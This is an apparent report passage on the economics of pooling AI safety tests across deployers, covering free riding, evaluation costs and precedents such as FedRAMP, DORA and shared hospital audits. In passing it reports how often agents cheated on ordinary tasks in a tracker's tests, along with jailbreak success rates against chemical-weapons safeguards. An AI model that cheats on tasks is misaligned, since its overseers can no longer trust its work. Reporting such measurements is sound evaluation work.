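The $110 million is a misleading baseline, because few deployers would spend $500,000 testing somebody else's model. Kennedy and colleagues observed that many just trust it. If each deployer spent $5,000 running a published list of dangerous requests, the total without sharing would be $11 million, less than under either shared scheme. Three shared tests reduce the total only if deployers would otherwise have spent more than $17,500 each on testing the base model. The better argument for sharing is that it replaces 200 superficial tests with three thorough ones for slightly more money.

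Deployers have a financial reason to buy superficial tests. Suppose the model has a flaw that would cause $1 million of harm at each deployer, and every $100,000 of testing halves the chance of missing it. A deployer that wants to minimise its total costs stops testing once another dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of the harm it has to pay for.

| Who decides | Harm they take into account | What they spend | Chance of missing the flaw |
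|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer whose customers bear nine-tenths of the harm | $100,000 | Nothing | 100 per cent |
| One deployer that bears all the harm itself | $1 million | About $280,000 | 14 per cent |
| All 200 deployers together, counting all the harm | $200 million | About $1.04 million | Less than 0.1 per cent |

The deployer in the top row buys no tests because the first dollar spent on them would save it only 69 cents. The deployers acting together spend less than four times as much as one careful deployer would, and they protect 200 organisations. The example assumes that somebody fixes the flaw once a tester finds it. The Belfer Center's figures suggest that this is optimistic.

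### What 100 small tests can find

Pooling can also make small tests more useful. Suppose 100 deployers each run a cheap test with a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 per cent

Without pooling, the same tests help hardly anyone. On average two deployers find the flaw and the other 98 never hear of it.

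This calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the 100 deployers form ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group runs the same test and gets the same result, the pool has only ten different tests and an 18 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A less obvious problem arises when all the teams use similar tools, which work on some flaws and not on others. In every row of the table, each team finds 2 per cent of flaws on average.

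| What the teams' tools can find | Chance that 10 teams find a given flaw | Chance that 100 teams find it |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw, with a 2 per cent chance per team | 18 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Half of all flaws, with a 4 per cent chance per team | 17 per cent | 49 per cent |
| A fifth of all flaws, with a 10 per cent chance per team | 13 per cent | 20 per cent |

With ten teams, the rows differ little. With 100, the pool finds almost everything its tools can find, so adding more teams of the same kind achieves almost nothing. The correlation between any two teams' results is only about 0.02 in the middle row and 0.08 in the bottom one. People comparing two red teams are unlikely to notice correlations this small, so the pool's members could easily believe they had an 87 per cent chance of catching a flaw when the real chance was 20 per cent.

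### Who would leave the testing to others

A pool also gives each member a reason to do less. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this with two parties. Each party chooses an effort *x*, pays *c* for each unit of it, and gains *v* if the system works. The chance that the system works is *P*, which depends on some combination *F* of the two efforts. One party's expected payoff is then:

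*P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂)) × *v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁

Varian compares three ways of combining the efforts, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer:

- Total effort: the sum of the efforts matters, as when many teams each try different prompts on the same model.
- Best shot: only the greatest effort matters. Once one team has found and shared a working attack, nobody gains by finding it again.
- Weakest link: only the smallest effort matters. If a patient's record passes through assistants at a hospital, a pharmacy and an insurer, a thief needs to trick only one of them.

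In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the testing. It does too little, because it ignores what the other party would gain. The other party may also be able to test for less. Suppose the bank would gain 10 from a safe model and pays 2 for each unit of testing, while the hospital group would gain 3 and pays 1. The bank does the testing because its ratio is higher, although the hospital group could do the same work for half the price.

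The shortfall in effort grows with the size of the group. Varian shows that when identical parties' efforts add up, the total effort they choose stays the same however many parties there are, while the total that would be best for the group rises as more parties join.

The weakest-link case is different because nobody can make up for someone else's neglect. Each party is willing to match the other's effort up to a point, so the one that cares least sets the level of effort for both. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* supported the prediction that people free ride least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones. The experiments also address why people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

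Searching for flaws in a shared model is closest to a best-shot public good, the kind where free riding is worst. Testing the bank's card-freezing tool is mostly not a public good, because the bank gets most of the benefit and no other deployer can do that testing for it. Deployers therefore have good reason to pay jointly for base-model tests and separately for tests of their own deployments.

Hiring three teams can create a smaller version of the same problem. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that having more people do the same check can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others to catch mistakes. A pool that pays for three tests should therefore hold each team accountable for its own results, including any flaws it missed that another team found.

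### Why members keep their findings to themselves

Even a deployer that runs its own tests may not share what it finds. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on computer security. Firm 1 minimises the sum of its expected loss from a breach and its security spending:

*P*₁(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

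Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two firms' spending, *P*₁ is the chance that firm 1 suffers a breach, *L*₁ is firm 1's loss if that happens, and *θ*₂ is the share of its security information that firm 2 passes on.

Suppose the bank and the hospital group would each spend $100,000 if they tested alone. If they share everything relevant, and each dollar one spends protects the other as much as 50 cents of the other's own spending, each spends about $67,000 and gets another $33,000 worth of protection from the other. Both are then as safe as before for a third less money.

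In this simple version of the model, sharing lowers costs without improving security. In the general version, security may improve or get worse. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is better off because the savings exceed the extra expected loss. But its customers may not be better off, if they bear losses that the firm does not count.

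These results assume that somebody can force the firms to share. If each firm can choose how much to share, then in the only equilibrium neither shares anything. When the bank tells the hospital group more, the hospital group can test less, so it has fewer findings to give the bank in return. Gordon and colleagues also mention a simpler reason not to share, which is that a firm may win customers when a rival suffers a breach, but their model leaves this out.

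The proposed fix is to charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if everyone tested and shared as much as they should. Each firm then has a reason to care about the others' losses as much as its own. This seems unlikely to work for 200 deployers, since one $1 million breach would produce a $1 million charge for each of the other 199 members. The body running the scheme would also have to know every member's risks in detail.

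*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) presents a more hopeful model, in which two firms compete for customers and better security can raise demand for both firms' products. Sharing and security spending then reinforce each other, and when one firm does more of either, the other does more too. The benefits are greater for larger firms and in more competitive industries. Sharing is still risky because leaked reports can damage a firm's sales and reputation, and a deployer may also fear liability.

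The two models lead to different advice because they describe different groups. The hospital group and the bank do not compete, and safer chatbots at banks would bring the hospital group few extra patients. Gordon and colleagues' warning therefore probably applies better to a pool that spans several industries. A pool of rival banks might do better, as Gal-Or and Ghose predict, provided customers care about the safety of banking chatbots. Both models are theoretical and predate AI deployers.

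How a pool should recruit members depends partly on how deployers respond to each other's decisions. In Varian's model, when parties decide in turn, whoever goes first may announce that it will do nothing and leave the other to pay. Gal-Or and Ghose instead find that firms share more when they join one after another, because an early member's commitment encourages the next. A pool that doesn't know which response to expect could write an agreement that takes effect only when, say, 50 deployers have signed, which would make waiting for others to pay less attractive.

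### What tests actually cost

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can replace some of the invented prices. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients, and *Risky-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of agents that help with everyday tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the computing costs of large evaluations, most of which measure ability rather than safety. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) gives the price of one kind of raw material for hacking tests.

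| What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| *BABA-Bench*: 47 simulated cases, three times each, on Claude Opus 5 | About $770 |
| *Risky-Bench*: about 1,000 tasks for one agent | $50–500 |
| PaperBench: one agent tries to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard: nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard with eight runs of everything | About $320,000 |
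| One serious, unpublished software vulnerability | $50,000–100,000 |

Rerunning a published safety test is so cheap that sharing the results would often waste money. If all 200 deployers ran *BABA-Bench* on Claude Opus 5 separately, they would spend about $154,000 in total. Sharing one set of results, at an assumed $10,000 per deployer, would cost them $2 million. Rerunning the test is this cheap only because somebody has already designed it and given it away, so for tests of this kind it makes more sense to share the materials than the scores.

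The cost rises quickly with repetition. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which agents succeeded 60 per cent of the time on a single run but only 25 per cent when they had to succeed on all eight runs. A tester that wants to know how reliably an agent behaves therefore has to pay for many runs. A deployer that keeps changing its product also has to pay for repeated testing. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), testing one version of a coding agent can cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and development may require dozens of such tests.

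The cost of a test also depends heavily on the model and the harness. At April 2025 prices, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one demanding test would cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and about $9 on DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face reports a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Spending more didn't reliably improve performance. One web-browsing agent cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42 per cent.

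Researchers can cut the computing needed for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but for tests of agents the best methods cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These methods are also less useful for red-teaming, because a small sample of questions may be enough to show which of two models is better but can easily miss the one question that reveals a rare flaw.

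Computing may not be the most expensive part of a thorough test. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request to build a harder hacking test that used unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy these on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which is at least the assumed price of a whole base-model test. Having 200 deployers buy them separately would be very wasteful, and giving all 200 a copy would be dangerous, so one tester should probably keep them and share only the results.

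Dziemian and colleagues ran a different sort of outside red-teaming, a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, which works out at less than $5 for each successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of computing, the platform and the organisers' time. The benefits went mainly to the sponsors. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full data. Deployers could use the published test software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model but on none of the closed ones.

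None of these figures, including the prize pool, shows what a professional red team charges. The closest is *Frontier AI Auditing*'s estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for its most limited audit. That is consistent with the assumed $500,000, but the audit covers more than testing a model. The assumed prices of a deployment test and of sharing are still guesses.

Batzner and colleagues put the cost of rerunning a result from their repository at no more than about $1.60 on average. But even a far more expensive result may be of little use to anyone else if the tester doesn't describe how it was produced. In the repository, 98 per cent of entries don't identify the service that ran the model. In one comparison, the same instructions selected two completely different sets of 1,000 examples because a newer version of a common software library ordered a table's rows differently. Recording such details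 takes the tester time and mostly benefits other people, so testers have little reason to do it unless someone pays them.

Public budgets are large compared with these prices. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. £60 million is about $80 million, which would pay for 160 base-model tests a year at the assumed price if the institute did nothing else. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government will add £120 million.

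### Five ways to pay

Whoever pays for the shared tests affects what the testers look for and what they are willing to report.

| Who pays | Why they might pay | What the tester may be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | One flaw can cost it sales to every deployer | Avoid upsetting the developer |
| Deployers who subscribe | A share of a good test costs less than a whole one | Concentrate on the largest subscribers' concerns |
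| All deployers, through a compulsory levy | They have no choice | Do routine work, because the income is guaranteed |
| Insurers | Fewer flaws mean fewer claims | Neglect harms that the policies don't cover |
| The state | The public may bear much of the harm | Follow the government's priorities |

There is a good economic case for charging the developer, which has the best access to the model and is the only party that can retrain it. Varian finds that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply should face a fine equal to the others' losses. For flaws in the base model, this is usually the developer. The developer can also pass the cost on through its prices, so every deployer pays part of it.

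If the developer paid for the testing, it would control both the tester's income and its access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they got only days with a new model, and researchers often have to share a single connection with a limit on requests. A developer can therefore weaken a test even while funding it. It would help if somebody else chose the tester and the contract fixed the fee, the access and the time in advance.

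Subscriptions would give deployers more control, but the price depends on how many join. With 200 subscribers, three base-model tests cost each subscriber a total of $7,500. If half of them leave because they expect to hear about serious flaws anyway, the rest pay $15,000 each, and more may leave. The service could keep its subscribers by withholding its findings from everyone else, but this would leave other deployers' customers exposed to flaws it knew about.

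A compulsory levy avoids this. The developer could collect it with its ordinary charges and pass it to an independent board. If deployers spent $150 million a year on the model, a levy of 1 per cent would pay for three tests, and the heaviest users would contribute the most. To keep the testers from becoming complacent, the board could make them compete for the work every few years and occasionally give them models with planted flaws. It could also hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only if no serious flaw came to light that they should have caught.

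Insurers would have a more direct interest in accurate tests, because they lose money if a tester misses a flaw that leads to claims. But an insurer with a small share of the market would face the same free-rider problem as a deployer, since its rivals would also benefit when its testers helped to fix a flaw. It would also have little reason to look for harms beyond the limits of its policies, including disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Gordon and colleagues suggest government-subsidised insurance, direct subsidies, variable membership fees and regulation as ways to encourage sharing.

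The state is better placed to pay for tests for rare, very serious harms, because it can count losses to people who are not customers of any deployer. But the government that funds the tester also wants the industry to succeed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a single package to help British AI companies grow and to protect the country from threats. Public bodies may also come to depend on developers for computing. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million of credits for using their models. An institute that relied on such credits for its tests would have to worry about losing them.

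A public institute would also have little reason to test one bank's card-freezing tool. The bank would still have to pay for that testing itself, and it will spend too little if its customers bear most of the losses.

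## Assessments made once and used by many

Sharing tests saves money only if organisations can rely on someone else's assessment, often one made for a different user. Anyone can already look up thousands of published results about AI models. Outside AI, employers, banks, government agencies and hospitals have tried to share assessments of software and suppliers, in some cases for more than a decade.

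### Looking up a model's results

A bank choosing a model could start with Every Eval Ever, the repository that Batzner and colleagues run. It could also look at Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, or at the safety benchmark that Ghosh, Luger and colleagues developed for MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics (*AILuminate*, 2025).

| Service | Who tests | What users can see | What stays private |
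|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Anyone, including the developer | Scores, settings and sometimes individual answers | Nothing by design, though testers leave a lot out |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Failure rates for each model | The test questions |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Grades for each model, overall and by type of hazard | A hidden set of test prompts |

Every Eval Ever collects results from tests that others have run and puts them in a common format. The format has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. One field records whether the tester was the model's developer, an outsider or the person contributing the record. In May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 different formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

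The repository still covers at most about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of model and benchmark. Coverage is also uneven, with five companies making 23 of the 24 most frequently tested AI systems. The bank will find more test results for a popular model than for an obscure one.

The common format is most useful for showing that two scores are not comparable. LLaMA 65B, an old Meta model, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the testers used different testing programs. If the bank had set a pass mark of 60, the choice of program would have decided whether the model passed. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores, with the details that explain the difference.

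Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the score for each answer with the official one. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, with low scores. On a factual-knowledge benchmark, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary random variation. They could spot these differences only because the individual answers were available, and even then could not always find the cause. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23 per cent of entries give the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

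Gray Swan avoids much of this inconsistency by writing and running the tests itself. By early December 2026, its tracker had reports on 78 models, based on 17 benchmarks. In its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95 per cent chance against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who has found a working attack can repeat it, but the calculation shows how a low success rate per attempt can become a high chance of success over many attempts.

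The tracker also shows that one model's result is a poor guide to the results of closely related models. In a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, although Google DeepMind makes both and the two reports are dated six days apart.

Some of the attacks come from public competitions. In the one that ended in late November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model.

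Users have to take some of this on trust. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops the bank from checking whether they resemble what its customers ask. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against attacks. In December it added results for a version of Nemotron named after its own product, Cygnet. The tracker has an independence policy, but anyone comparing that entry with a competitor's would be relying on the seller's test.

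### What a grade covers

AILuminate goes furthest in making test results usable by non-experts. It gives a model one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on its replies to requests in 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the first version used more than 24,000 prompts, and that developers of the tested models did not see the prompts or the automated judge in advance. A group of specialised models judges the replies, and people check a small sample of its decisions.

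Most of the grades compare the model with a reference system built from models available at the time. "Good" means that the model gave roughly as many unacceptable replies as the reference system, and "Very Good" means less than half as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, of at most one unacceptable reply in 1,000. A "Good" grade therefore does not mean that a model is safe enough for a hospital group to use with patients.

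MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) invites deployers to use the grades when they assess suppliers. The grades are reasonable evidence for that purpose, as long as the deployer knows what they leave out. The first version covers general-purpose chatbots in English, with one request and one reply. It therefore misses harm that develops over a long conversation, which matters a lot to the tutoring company, and it does not test tool use. MLCommons has since published results for French and is working on Chinese and Hindi.

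Grades for normal use also don't measure how well a model resists attacks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in normal use, but all the tested models did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons has a draft benchmark that measures this decline, using the same hazards and grading method.

Employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google helped design AILuminate, which could be used to grade their own companies' models. Ghosh and colleagues describe a working group that was open to anyone and made design decisions by consensus, and MLCommons' board includes academics and small companies. This is probably better than a test that one developer controls, but developers deciding by consensus might leave out tests on which they would all do badly.

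Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety. They intend the benchmark for both developers and companies that build products, so the bank could run it on its finished assistant as well as look up the model's grade. Participants in the workshop that Partnership on AI held with MLCommons similarly wanted organisations that fine-tune a model to test it again afterwards, and organisations that build it into products to keep retesting as the developer updates it.

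### Sharing the testers instead of the results

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shared expertise. The 2025 scheme matched deployers with specialist testing firms, and each firm tested its partner's real product. The organisers published what the participants had learned about testing methods.

Nobody outside a pair could rely on that pair's results, because a test of whether a hospital's tool summarises medical reports correctly is no evidence about a bank's chatbot. Other deployers could, however, reuse the advice. Participants found that deciding what to test was one of the hardest parts, and they usually had to create their own test data because nothing suitable existed. Testers also found it useful to check the intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final output. Automated judges were practical at scale, but people had to check and calibrate them.

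The pilot worked well enough for the organisers to make it permanent. Their report covers what the participants learned, but not whether the tested products went on to cause fewer problems than untested ones. An arrangement like this saves deployers from having to find a competent tester and work out a method from scratch, but they still need to have their products tested.

### An audit that uses other employers' data

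New York City has a law that deals directly with borrowed audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates:

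impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Many employers buy the same tool, so the city's rules let an auditor combine their records. But an employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The tool's vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for making sure it is done.

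This is a clever way to deal with free riding. Users can rely on an existing audit when they start, but they have to contribute to it later. The approach would be easy to copy for AI models. The tutoring company could rely on the pool's results when it launches its homework helper, and a year later it would have to add its own.

The rule does less to ensure that a combined audit is accurate for each employer. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 50 men at each employer. It selects 48 women at each of nine employers, but only 25 at the tenth. The combined ratio for women is 0.91, well above the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5, but it can publish 0.91 because it contributed its data. The city could fix this by requiring auditors to give each contributor its own figures as well.

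There is little evidence about how well these shared audits work, because few employers have published any audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

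### Banks that test their suppliers together

EU law allows several financial institutions to meet a testing requirement with one shared test. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain banks and other institutions to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into live systems. Many institutions use the same cloud and software suppliers, and separate tests of the same supplier for each institution could harm the supplier's other customers.

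DORA allows a pooled test only where the supplier's involvement would probably endanger its service to customers that the act does not cover, or those customers' confidentiality. The supplier hires an outside tester, and one designated institution directs the work. The test must cover the services that support the participants' critical or important functions, and the number of participants has to suit the complexity of those services. Each institution can count the pooled test as its own but stays fully responsible for complying with the act.

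Lawmakers wrote these rules to address cyberattacks, but a developer whose model runs inside dozens of banks is in much the same position as a cloud company. An EU bank that depended on such a model for an important function might well want it included in a pooled test. DORA's pooled tests have almost no public track record yet because the detailed technical rules only took effect in mid-2025.

Banks have more experience of auditing suppliers together. Deutsche Börse and other institutions started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017, and its members include dozens of European banks, insurers and other financial firms. Auditors from these firms have jointly examined the cloud services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Suppliers like this arrangement because they can answer one set of questions instead of forty. Members get access to a very large company that might not make much time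 for any one of them.

The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allow banks to use joint audits under certain conditions. A bank must satisfy itself that the auditors are competent and that the audit covers the systems and controls the bank depends on, and it must keep assessing the reports. For important functions, it also needs a contractual right to ask for a wider audit and to carry out its own. A bank may not rely indefinitely on a supplier's certificates alone.

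Most of what the public knows about these joint audits comes from the members and suppliers, who have reasons to be positive. Their accounts are still good evidence that competitors can share an assessment for years if they all need it and a regulator has told them how.

### Do once, use many times

The closest precedent for many deployers using one model is probably FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It began in 2011 with the motto "do once, use many times". In its traditional form, it works like this:

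1. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test its service against a standard list of security controls.
2. One agency reviews the results and authorises the service for its own use.
3. The documents and test results become available to other agencies.
4. A second agency reads them, sets up the controls that are the customer's job, such as managing its users' accounts, and issues its own authorisation.
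5. The company reports on vulnerabilities every month, and an assessor tests the service again every year.

Agencies have reused these assessments often. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the number of authorisations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60 per cent between July 2019 and April 2023. But the savings are hard to measure, because agencies and cloud companies had not tracked their costs consistently and gave the GAO estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

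Agencies were also slow to trust each other. In a 2019 GAO report, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use the programme. Some repeated reviews that another agency had already done. They had some reason to, because the official who signs an authorisation has to answer for a breach, whoever did the assessment. An agency that handles tax records may also want stricter protection than one that publishes maps.

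In 2022 Congress tried to solve this by requiring agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. An agency can still ask for more if it can show a need, and it remains responsible for its own security.

The first agency did most of the work but later agencies got most of the benefit, so companies often struggled to find an agency willing to go first. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a new route, called 20x, that needs no sponsoring agency and relies more on automated checks. Deployers of an AI model could face the same difficulty if their scheme depended on one of them volunteering to commission the first test.

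FedRAMP is a less helpful precedent in one respect. A security control, such as encrypting stored data, usually does the same thing for every customer. A model's safeguards may work 99 times and fail on the hundredth, and the customer's own system prompt or documents can change how often they fail. An AI version of FedRAMP would need to give customers failure rates and test conditions as well as a list of controls.

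### Assurance laboratories or local validation

American hospitals have argued for several years about whether to share the safety testing of AI. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed shared laboratories that would test medical AI on data from many hospitals and publish reports on its performance. Smaller hospitals, which cannot afford a data science team, would benefit most. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea.

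One objection to shared testing is that a laboratory's patients differ from the hospital's. This can be a serious problem, as with Epic's sepsis tool, whose results ranged from useful to worse than chance at different sites. In 2023, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a tool on its own data before using it and keep repeating the test afterwards.

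Shah and Pencina co-wrote both proposals, which seem opposed but fit together if the laboratory weeds out bad tools and describes where the good ones have worked, while the hospital checks whether a tool works on its own wards. Many hospitals skip that check. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

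The hospitals that most need a shared assessment are also the least able to check whether it applies to them. A laboratory could help by sending a test kit with its report. A hospital would run the kit on its own records, without the records leaving the building, and compare its results with the laboratory's.

The other objection was that the coalition's members included large technology companies and leading academic hospitals, which some politicians feared would end up certifying their smaller competitors. In 2025 senior officials at the US health department publicly rejected giving the coalition anything like a regulator's role. The coalition has since put more effort into a standard model card and guidance written with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

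### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest AI developers are now planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that raises the same worry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies wanted to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

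*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of the plan, in Chinese. The Authority would support third-party testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and specify what developers must do to keep their voluntary promises. It would also decide who is qualified to audit developers, which could matter most to deployers because the bank currently has no simple way to tell a rigorous auditor from a weak one.

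The working group has not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They want to add to its tests, and nobody has decided how to divide the work. If the Authority only sets standards, several auditors could examine the same model in comparable ways. If it does the testing, every deployer could end up depending on the methods of a single organisation run by the developers.

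The choice of scientific adviser raises a related problem. The candidates under discussion include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but unless the Authority had firm rules about conflicts of interest, an adviser from METR would help set the standards by which the Authority certifies METR. 李 notes that the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its list.

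The companies are modelling the Authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The Authority would have no government oversight, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its enforcement powers remain undefined.

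The companies originally wanted the government involved. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on the history of financial regulation. It accepts that such bodies can do a narrow job but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

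Some people in the industry fear that the Authority would shut out competitors, especially developers of open-weight models. The Authority would set the thresholds for which models need an assessment, and its founders would presumably have a strong say in them. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round.

Developers left out of the scheme would avoid the cost of an audit, but they would lose customers if banks and hospitals started to insist on models that had met the Authority's standards, however safe their own models were. Joining would be expensive for smaller developers, since an audit costs about the same whether a developer has ten customers or ten thousand. The founders could reduce both problems by publishing the standards, letting any developer apply, and charging according to revenue. They have not announced any membership rules.

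They had not announced a launch either by early December 2026, and other plans may overtake theirs. The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord have pledged to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan reports that they have also pledged to put minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, they will probably be choosing auditors before the Authority can certify any. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. If any passed, the Authority would have to fit in with the new regulator or lose much of its purpose.

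### When others could rely on the result

FedRAMP and the banks' joint audits have the longest records of reuse. Both deal with computer security, which is easier to describe in a standard way than a model's behaviour, so they may make reuse look simpler than it would be for AI. But they suggest several things that a shared test of the hospital group's, the bank's and the tutoring company's model would need:

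- Everyone has to know where the shared assessment stops. FedRAMP's documents tell an agency which controls it must set up itself. A report on the model should say just as clearly that it covers the spring release with the developer's standard filters, and that it does not cover fine-tuned versions, added documents or tools.
- Users need to see the evidence. A grade is enough for drawing up a shortlist, but a bank that joins an audit of its cloud supplier can check the scope and ask for more. The two LLaMA scores show what can go wrong when people have only a number.
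- The assessment has to keep up with the product. FedRAMP's monthly reports would be a sensible minimum for a model that the developer changes several times a year, along with a warning before each change.
- Existing users should contribute something, as New York's rules require. For an AI model, this could be the results of a short standard test that each deployer runs on its own product. It would also show the others how much results vary between deployments.

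Permission to rely on the result may be the hardest thing to arrange. Federal agencies had a shared assessment available for years and still repeated the work, because the official who signed had nothing to gain from trusting an official at another agency. Congress had to tell agencies to presume that the shared assessment was adequate. DORA similarly lets banks count a pooled test as their own.

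The regulator of the bank in the example is used to shared assessments and could extend them to AI models. The tutoring company has nobody to tell it that reading a shared report was enough, so if a pupil comes to harm, the company may have to persuade a court that it was.

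## Liability, competition law and confidentiality

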